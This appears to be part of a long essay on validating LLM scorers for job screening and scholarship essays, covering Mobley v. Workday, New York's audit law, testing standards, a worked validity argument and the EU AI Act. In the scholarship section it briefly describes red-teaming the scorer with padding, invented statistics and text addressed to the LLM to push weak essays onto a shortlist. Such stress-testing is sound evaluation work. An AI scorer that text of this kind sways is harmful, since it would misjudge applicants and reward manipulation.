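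A presumption that selection procedures are job-related affects who has to prove what in court, but not whether a score predicts anything. A hospital that hires by an unvalidated score may get worse nurses whether or not anyone sues. The Justice Department's worry about pressure has some merit for LLM screeners, because a vendor could adjust a model until its ratios look right, which might produce the kind of overcorrection that Castleman and colleagues suspect. But good criterion evidence reduces that pressure by giving an employer a reason to keep a useful score even when its ratio looks bad.

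### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched American case about AI screening, Mobley v. Workday, could be decided without evidence on whether the scores predict job performance. Mobley, a rejected applicant, sued the software company Workday in federal court in California in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The court allowed him to argue that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes this decision partly to a wish to avoid loopholes in liability. The European court had a similar concern about credit scores.

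In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 did. The Justice Department's opinion expressly leaves age claims aside. Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view that two federal appeals courts have taken, according to the trade publication HR Dive. In June the judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*) but did not rule on whether discrimination had occurred.

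On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up the age-discrimination collective and reject the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data exchanged in the case contain no ages. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

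If Workday is right about the data, nobody can use them to calculate a selection rate for older applicants, let alone a four-fifths ratio. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker. People join a case like this because employers turned them down, so their accounts would look alike even if the features doubled the rejection rate. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants, by age, with the features on and off.

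### What New York City's audits reveal

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers that rely on automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The city wanted these figures published without a lawsuit. Penalties can reach $1,500 a day per violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

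Enforcement has been weak. A state comptroller's review published in December 2025 found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where city officials had found only one. The law also covers only tools that largely replace or guide a person's discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A company that hasn't published an audit may therefore use no such tool, believe its tool is exempt, or be breaking the law.

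The published audits needn't cover age or disability, so they could not have settled the dispute in *Mobley*. The city also doesn't require evidence that scores are related to the job, so the lottery from the earlier example could pass a New York audit every year. The EU's planned duties for high-risk systems, by contrast, include accuracy. A Connecticut law took effect in October 2026. Mills reports that it bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, which may encourage them to ask vendors for better evidence.

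### Compared with a recruiter

Employers and vendors can fairly object that critics hold LLMs to a standard that people have never met. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to American employers, and résumés with names common among white people got about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black people. Human judgement is also often poorly validated. Sackett and colleagues estimate that unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like, correlate with job performance at only 0.19, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews, in which everyone gets the same job-related questions.

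Castleman and colleagues mention firms that screen hundreds of thousands of résumés for a single posting. Nobody reads that many carefully, so without an LLM the firm might filter by keyword or stop after the first few hundred. An LLM is also easier to test than a recruiter, because a researcher can give it the same résumé under a thousand names. A recruiter would soon become suspicious.

These are good reasons to compare LLMs with real recruiters instead of perfect ones, but they don't show that LLMs do better. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. They configure it differently, but a fault in a shared model could still lead many of them to reject the same person. Leaving the final decision to a recruiter may not help much. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, people who saw recommendations from a biased AI favoured the same group as the AI up to 90%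 of the time.

An employer could run an experiment to find out whether an LLM or its usual recruiters choose better employees for its own jobs. It would assign applications at random to one or the other, hire the same number of people from each half, and have supervisors who don't know which method selected whom rate their work a year later. The employer wouldn't need to guess how the rejected applicants would have performed, because it would compare only the people it hired. It would still have to check selection rates by group, since a method can find excellent employees while overlooking equally good people of one sex or race.

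## What evidence to require before scores decide

Several professional bodies and research groups have published lists of the evidence to collect before relying on an automated score. Some set exact limits for agreement with human raters. These groups mostly ask questions about consequences, and they rarely say which answers should rule out using the score.

### What existing frameworks ask for

*Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021), written for the testing company ACT, lists ten standards drawn from 16 earlier sources. The standard on consequences has no numerical limits, unlike the standard on agreement, which has five. Much of the support for the consequences standard consists of questions from Williamson, Xi and Breyer's 2012 framework, such as "What consequences will the use of automated scoring bring about?"

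Williamson, Xi and Breyer sort the evidence into five areas:

- whether the scorer suits the purpose of the test
- how well it agrees with human raters
- how its scores relate to independent measures
- whether the scores hold up across tasks and versions of the test
- what the scores lead to, for test takers in general and for particular groups

In the last area, they suggest checking whether machine scoring causes more wrong decisions than human scoring, and whether people start to interpret scores, teach or prepare differently. But they give no limit for any of these effects. Their limit for groups, 0.10 standard deviations, applies to the gap between machine and human averages. Burstein and LaFlair match the five areas to steps in a validity argument, and their example for the last area is telling users about the scorer's strengths and limitations. A school could do that thoroughly without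 finding out how the scores affected its students.

In their 2014 chapter on validity, AERA, APA and NCME are firmer about who must supply evidence. Anyone who states or implies that using a score will have a certain outcome, such as lower training costs or an indirect benefit like better teaching, must give grounds for expecting it. If scores are used to assign people to different treatments, the tester should show, where feasible, which people benefit from which treatment. Whoever decides to use the test is responsible for evaluating its unintended effects, so a school can't leave this to the vendor. The three organizations leave the amount of evidence needed to professional judgment, but accept that higher stakes may call for more.

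AERA, APA and NCME are revising the *Standards*. They named a committee for the revision in June 2024, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists an April session on the foundations chapters, which include validity. At another joint session, AERA and NCME invited comments on major changes to the operations chapters, which include scoring. The three associations' official website still offers the 2014 edition as the latest.

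In an ETS study of GPT-4, Casabianca and colleagues compare the evidence needed for human raters, for engines with hand-made features and for generative AI. They call for more evidence about generative AI than about the older engines, because generative models are less transparent and may be inconsistent. They include consequences as a category of evidence, but ETS had no data on them.

The International Test Commission (ITC) and the Association of Test Publishers (ATP) give advice on digital tests in *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment* (2022), which they updated in July 2025 to cover generative AI. The guidelines promote good practice and are not mandatory, according to the committee's page, *Welcome to the ITC/ATP Technology Based Assessment Guidelines (TBA) Committee*, so they can't oblige a tester to collect evidence on consequences.

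The newest framework, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, September 2026), consists of 45 questions for people who use LLM judges, including whether they should evaluate the quality in question at all. The last three cover what harm wrong results could do, how the judge's social effects compare with those of alternatives, and what could go wrong if someone bases decisions on the results. An organisation could answer all 45 honestly, describe a serious harm and use the judge anyway. Chehbouni and colleagues developed the cards around summarising text, making models safer and labelling data, and caution that the cards may not suit every other use.

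Medicine has a clearer example of evidence on consequences. *Consequences Validity Evidence* (2025) describes how mammograms produce false alarms that lead to unnecessary biopsies and distress, but most experts agree that yearly screening benefits women aged 50 to 74 because it greatly reduces the harm from breast cancer. Screening should not be automatic for younger women, whose mammograms are harder to read and more often give false alarms. Reaching such a conclusion about an essay score requires comparing what happens to people with and without the score, separately for different groups.

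### A validity argument for scholarship essays

Suppose a foundation gets 4,000 applications a year for 200 scholarships. Each applicant writes an essay of about 600 words at home, arguing for a change to a law or a school rule. At present, one volunteer scores each essay out of 100. The 600 applicants with the highest scores go on a shortlist, and a committee reads their essays closely and picks the winners. The foundation wants to replace the volunteers with an LLM. It would then turn down 3,400 applicants without anyone reading their essays.

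The foundation defines the construct as the ability to build and support an argument in writing. It wants to give scholarships to the applicants who do this best. The table lists what the foundation would have to show for each of Kane's inferences.

| Inference | Claim | Most likely rebuttal | Study | Result that stops the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score reflects how well the essay argues | The LLM rewards length, polish or standard English | Independent scoring by careful readers, edited essays and deliberate attacks | A group's scores differ from the readers' by more than 0.10 standard deviations, edits to style change who makes the shortlist, or a reusable trick gets weak essays onto it |
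| Generalization | The applicant would do about as well on another topic | The applicant was lucky with this topic | 1,000 applicants write a second essay | Fewer than half of the applicants who make the shortlist with one essay make it with the other |
| Extrapolation | High scorers also argue better in university coursework | A parent or an AI wrote the essay | Supervised essays, then first-year papers | The LLM's scores predict the quality of this work less well than the volunteers' scores do |
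| Decision | The LLM finds at least as many deserving winners as the volunteers | It drops people the committee would have funded | The committee reads both shortlists without knowing which is which | The committee would fund fewer of the people whom only the LLM chose |

The limits in the last column are judgements, and another foundation might choose different ones. But the foundation should write them down before it sees any results, because people who have already paid for a scorer can easily find reasons to excuse a disappointing one.

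#### Scoring

The careful readers should be trained, and they shouldn't see the LLM's scores. Powers, Escoffery and Duchnowski (2015, quoted by Wood and colleagues) propose the useful refinement of telling some readers to read slowly and others quickly. Better agreement with the slow readers supports the LLM's scores, while better agreement with the quick readers suggests the LLM may be responding to features that stand out at a glance, such as length.

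How many essays the readers must score depends on how precisely the foundation wants to know the gap between human and LLM scores in each group. If both sets of scores have standard deviation $s$ and they correlate at $r$, the difference between the two scores for one essay has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

With $r = 0.8$ this is about $0.63s$. For a 95% margin of error of $0.05s$ on the average difference, the number of essays $n$ must satisfy

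$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2(1-0.8)}{n}} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.4}{0.05^2} \approx 615.$$

The foundation therefore needs about 615 essays from every group it wants to check. With that many, an estimated gap of 0.05 or less would be good evidence that the true gap is below the limit of 0.10. If the correlation were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the foundation would need about 1,230 essays per group. At a correlation of 0.8, it would also need about 1,230 from each of two groups to estimate, to within 0.05, how much more generously the LLM scores one group than the other.

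If a group makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample would need about 12,300 essays, or three years of applications, to include 615 from that group. The foundation could instead have every essay from the group scored, but a year's 200 essays would give a margin of error of about 0.09, enough to rule out a gap of 0.10 only if the estimated gap was almost zero. It would do better to combine several years, or to share data with other foundations that use the same model, prompt and task. Otherwise it should say openly that it doesn't know whether the LLM is fair to that group.

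The careful readers may have prejudices of their own, so the foundation also needs to test the LLM on edited essays. It could change the dialect, length or polish of one copy of an essay while keeping the argument, and remove only a key piece of evidence from another. The LLM's score should change only for the copy with the missing evidence.

For the adversarial test, the foundation could pay people to get weak essays onto the shortlist with padding, stock phrases, invented statistics or text addressed to the LLM. Suppose they make 300 attempts and all of them fail. If 1% of such attempts normally succeeded, the probability of this result would be

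$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05,$$

so the foundation could be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But the success rate matters less if applicants can copy a trick from a forum. One trick that works every time is enough to stop the use, even if the other 299 attempts failed.

#### Generalization and extrapolation

One essay is probably too little evidence for a decision, whoever scores it. If scores on two essays correlate at 0.6 and follow a normal distribution, only about 45% of the people in the top 15% on one essay will also be in the top 15% on the other. The LLM would then fail the foundation's test, but the volunteers might fail it too. A more consistent LLM may not help much, because people write better on some topics than on others. The foundation could ask for two shorter essays and average the scores, or let the committee read more than 600.

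To test the extrapolation inference, the foundation could invite a random sample of applicants to write another essay under supervision, without access to AI. If the scores on their original essays, written at home, have little connection to how well they write under supervision, the foundation would learn little about the applicants from those scores, even if the LLM scored the essays correctly. A year later, the foundation could pay the same people for a copy of a first-year university paper and have lecturers mark the papers without knowing anyone's scores. The sample must include applicants who didn't get a scholarship, or the foundation will have the employer's problem of seeing results only for the people it chose. Some people will have used AI on their university papers too, so the supervised essays are still useful.

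#### The decision and the realistic alternative

The LLM needs to do at least as well as whatever the foundation would otherwise use, not as well as an ideal judge. Here the alternative is volunteers reading one essay after another in the evenings. The comparison should also include inexpensive improvements to that alternative. AERA, APA and NCME mention the "missed opportunities" when a school system adopts computer scoring for consistency and so gives up the educational benefit of training teachers to grade more consistently. A half-day of training for the volunteers might achieve much of what the foundation hopes to get from the LLM.

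The LLM's scores can correlate highly with the volunteers' and still produce a very different shortlist. If the correlation is 0.8 and each shortlist takes the top 15%, the two will share only about 365 of their 600 applicants. The other 235 or so places will go to different people depending on whether the LLM or the volunteers do the scoring.

The choice of scorer matters only for these 470 people, so the committee should read all of their essays, mixed together and without scores. If it would fund 40 of the people only the volunteers chose and 25 of the people only the LLM chose, the volunteers did better. A difference as small as 40 to 37 could easily be luck, so the foundation would need another year's results before drawing a conclusion.

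Any savings also count. If using the LLM saves enough money to fund four more scholarships, a slightly worse shortlist might be acceptable, provided the foundation spends the money on them.

The foundation may also claim that its money helps winners finish their degrees. This claim needs separate evidence, because the best writers may be the people who would have finished anyway. If the committee finds 120 applicants equally deserving and has 60 scholarships left, it could award them by lottery and compare how many winners and losers graduate. If about 70% normally graduate, the margin of error on the difference is 16 percentage points with one year's applicants and about 7 points with five years' applicants. The foundation would need far more data to learn whether the LLM or the volunteers are better at finding people whom the money helps. A foundation of this size should probably claim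 only that it rewards good writing.

### A trial before the scores count

In the first year, the LLM should score every essay, but nobody should see the scores until the committee has chosen the winners. Volunteers decide the shortlist as before. The foundation can then carry out most of the studies above with this year's essays, and nobody will lose a scholarship because the LLM scored badly.

These applicants wrote for human readers, though, and people may write differently for a machine. In the second year, the foundation could announce that an LLM will help choose the shortlist, but use it only to add people. The committee would read the volunteers' 600 choices and the 235 or so that the LLM adds. The foundation should then repeat the scoring study and the attacks, because the new applicants will have had a reason to find out what the LLM scores highly.

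In the third year, the LLM could reject the lowest-scoring half of applicants while volunteers score the remaining essays and a random sample of the rejected ones. The LLM should choose the shortlist alone only if the results hold up in all three years. The process takes this long because the foundation runs only one competition a year. A university that admits students every term, or an employer that hires every week, could finish the same stages sooner, except for the parts that depend on later grades or job performance.

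### Duties after launch

The evidence from the trial applies only to the model, prompt and settings tested. The foundation should record all three and keep them fixed throughout each round of applications, so that every applicant in a round has the same scorer. If it has to change the model during a round, it should rescore every essay. It also needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep the old version available or give enough notice for a new study. *Artificial Intelligence and State Assessment Contracts* (Rupp, 2026) addresses this kind of problem for American states by turning technical guidance on AI into contract language.

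Before each round and before any change of version, the foundation should have the LLM rescore a reference set of perhaps 500 old essays, as in ETS's trend scoring, and count how many cross the shortlist boundary. If 20 cross it, a change of version would affect about 4% of applicants, or 160 people a year. The foundation must keep these essays private, since a model trained on them may score them differently from essays it hasn't seen.

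The reference set can't show whether the applicants have changed. Wood and colleagues recommend considering recalibration when the test takers change, when the distribution of human scores changes, or when agreement between human and machine scores falls. The foundation needs new human scores to detect the last two.

Random audits provide these scores, and they should concentrate on rejected essays because the committee reads the others anyway. Suppose readers score 300 of the 3,400 rejected essays and would have shortlisted nine of them, or 3%. That suggests about 100 such essays among all those rejected, though the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 190. Readers will have chosen some of these by mistake, so the foundation should compare the 3% with the same figure for essays that volunteers rejected during the trial. An audit of this size can still miss a rare fault, as the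 Massachusetts case showed, so the foundation should also have people read any essay whose score looks inconsistent with the applicant's school grades.

Any applicant should be able to request a free human reading without a teacher's support. The reader shouldn't see the LLM's score. If 5% of rejected applicants appeal and each reading takes ten minutes, the work comes to about 28 hours a year. When an appeal reveals a fault, the foundation should look for other essays with the same fault, as Massachusetts did.

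Somebody also has to watch for essays that need a response other than a score. Wood and colleagues list procedures for "alert papers", which suggest cheating or contain disturbing material such as a threat of self-harm. A volunteer who read such an essay would probably tell someone, but if an LLM reads it and returns only a score, nobody will know to respond.

Finally, each new use of the scores needs its own argument, though not every study has to be repeated. If a university wants to use the foundation's scores for admissions, the evidence on scoring may carry over, provided the task and the applicants are similar. Evidence that the committee liked the LLM's shortlist doesn't carry over, because the university isn't choosing scholarship winners. It would have to find out whether the students it admits using the scores do better than those it would otherwise have admitted.

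### What the EU's AI Act will require

Some of these duties will become law in the European Union. In *Ethical AI for language assessment*, Galaczi and Pastorino-Campos (2025) argue that the use of AI in high-stakes language tests should be regulated, because the results can significantly affect people's education, jobs and social opportunities. The EU's AI Act is based on similar reasoning. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they decide who gets into a school or university, evaluate what students have learned, filter job applications or assess candidates. Duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

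Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable and representative data, check that data for bias, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must design the system so that people can oversee it and override its output. It must also make the system appropriately accurate, state its accuracy in the instructions, and monitor its performance after it goes on sale. The organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, keep the logs and tell people that the system is involved in decisions about them. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

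Under the Act, an organisation that turns a general chatbot into an admissions scorer can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. It then can't rely only on the chatbot developer's tests, which fits the principle of fresh validation well.

However, a company could meet all these duties without a complete validity argument. The Act requires accuracy but doesn't specify what an essay score should accurately measure. A vendor could report how closely its scores agree with those of human raters, which supports the scoring inference and little else. The Act doesn't require evidence that the score predicts later work, that the decision helps anyone, or that the system does better than the people it replaces. In education and employment, the provider also normally checks its own compliance.

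The fundamental rights impact assessment is the closest the EU AI Act comes to requiring evidence on consequences. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must complete one before they first use most high-risk systems. They have to identify who might be affected, what harm could result and what they would do about it. This is a forecast, and the Act doesn't require anyone to compare it later with what happened to the people scored. The right to an explanation is also limited, because a university could correctly explain that a low essay score led to a rejection without knowing why the LLM gave the essay that score.

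The Act may not apply to the scholarship essays. Scholarships are not admissions, and it is debatable whether an essay about changing a law measures what someone has learned at school. A provider can also avoid the high-risk duties by showing that its system does only preparatory work and poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. The foundation would be unwise to make its standard of evidence depend on the answers to these questions, since a wrongly rejected applicant loses the scholarship either way.

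### Whether this is a double standard

A vendor could object that human raters have never had to meet these requirements. The volunteers never had to score a reference set every year. Nobody edited essays to test whether the volunteers disliked a dialect, or checked that their average score for every group was within 0.10 standard deviations of careful readers' average. If the foundation keeps the volunteers on for three more years while it tests an LLM that would have done better, some applicants will miss out on a scholarship because the foundation was cautious.

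The objection often describes practice accurately, but professional standards already set substantial requirements for human scoring. The 2014 *Standards*, as quoted by Wood and colleagues, require testers to document how they select, train and monitor scorers and to check for drift over time. They also call for evidence on relevant groups of test takers, whoever does the scoring. In 2013 guidance, American state school officials and test publishers asked that AI meet "the same standards for accuracy and reliability" as human scoring. Scholarship committees have mostly ignored such rules, and it would be odd to let that neglect determine how much evidence to require for the LLM judges that replace them.

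The foundation can best answer the objection by testing both the LLM and the volunteers. The trial already collects the volunteers' scores, so checking them for group gaps and padding would take little extra work. Where it can, the foundation should also compare the LLM with the volunteers instead of with a fixed limit. If the LLM's gap for one group is 0.12 and the volunteers' is 0.30, rejecting the LLM for exceeding a limit of 0.10 would leave that group worse off. In that case the foundation should use the LLM and keep working to reduce the gap.

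Some of the extra demands on LLMs are justified. Suppose one volunteer in 20 marks down a dialect, and one LLM in 20 does the same. With 20 volunteers, about 5% of the essays in that dialect get an unfair score. If a foundation chooses the faulty LLM, all of them do. The average harm is the same, but the LLM's errors all fall on the same people, who may be marked down again by the same model when they apply elsewhere. Tricks for raising scores also spread more easily with an LLM, because the same model scores every essay. A student who discovers that one volunteer likes quotations from Lincoln can't help others much by telling them, because their essays will probably go to a different volunteer.

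Testing an LLM is also more worthwhile than testing volunteers, because one study covers every essay the model scores until someone changes the version. A foundation with 20 volunteers would have to test each of them, though each reads only 200 essays, and start again when they leave. The 615 essays needed per group are a lot for one foundation but few for a vendor with hundreds of customers, so the vendor should do most of this work and publish the results.

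The amount of evidence required should also be proportionate to the stakes. An LLM that comments on a draft before the deadline needs little evidence, because the applicant can ignore the comments. A charity with 60 applicants can't carry out most of these studies, and it has little reason to try, since one person could read all the essays in about ten hours.
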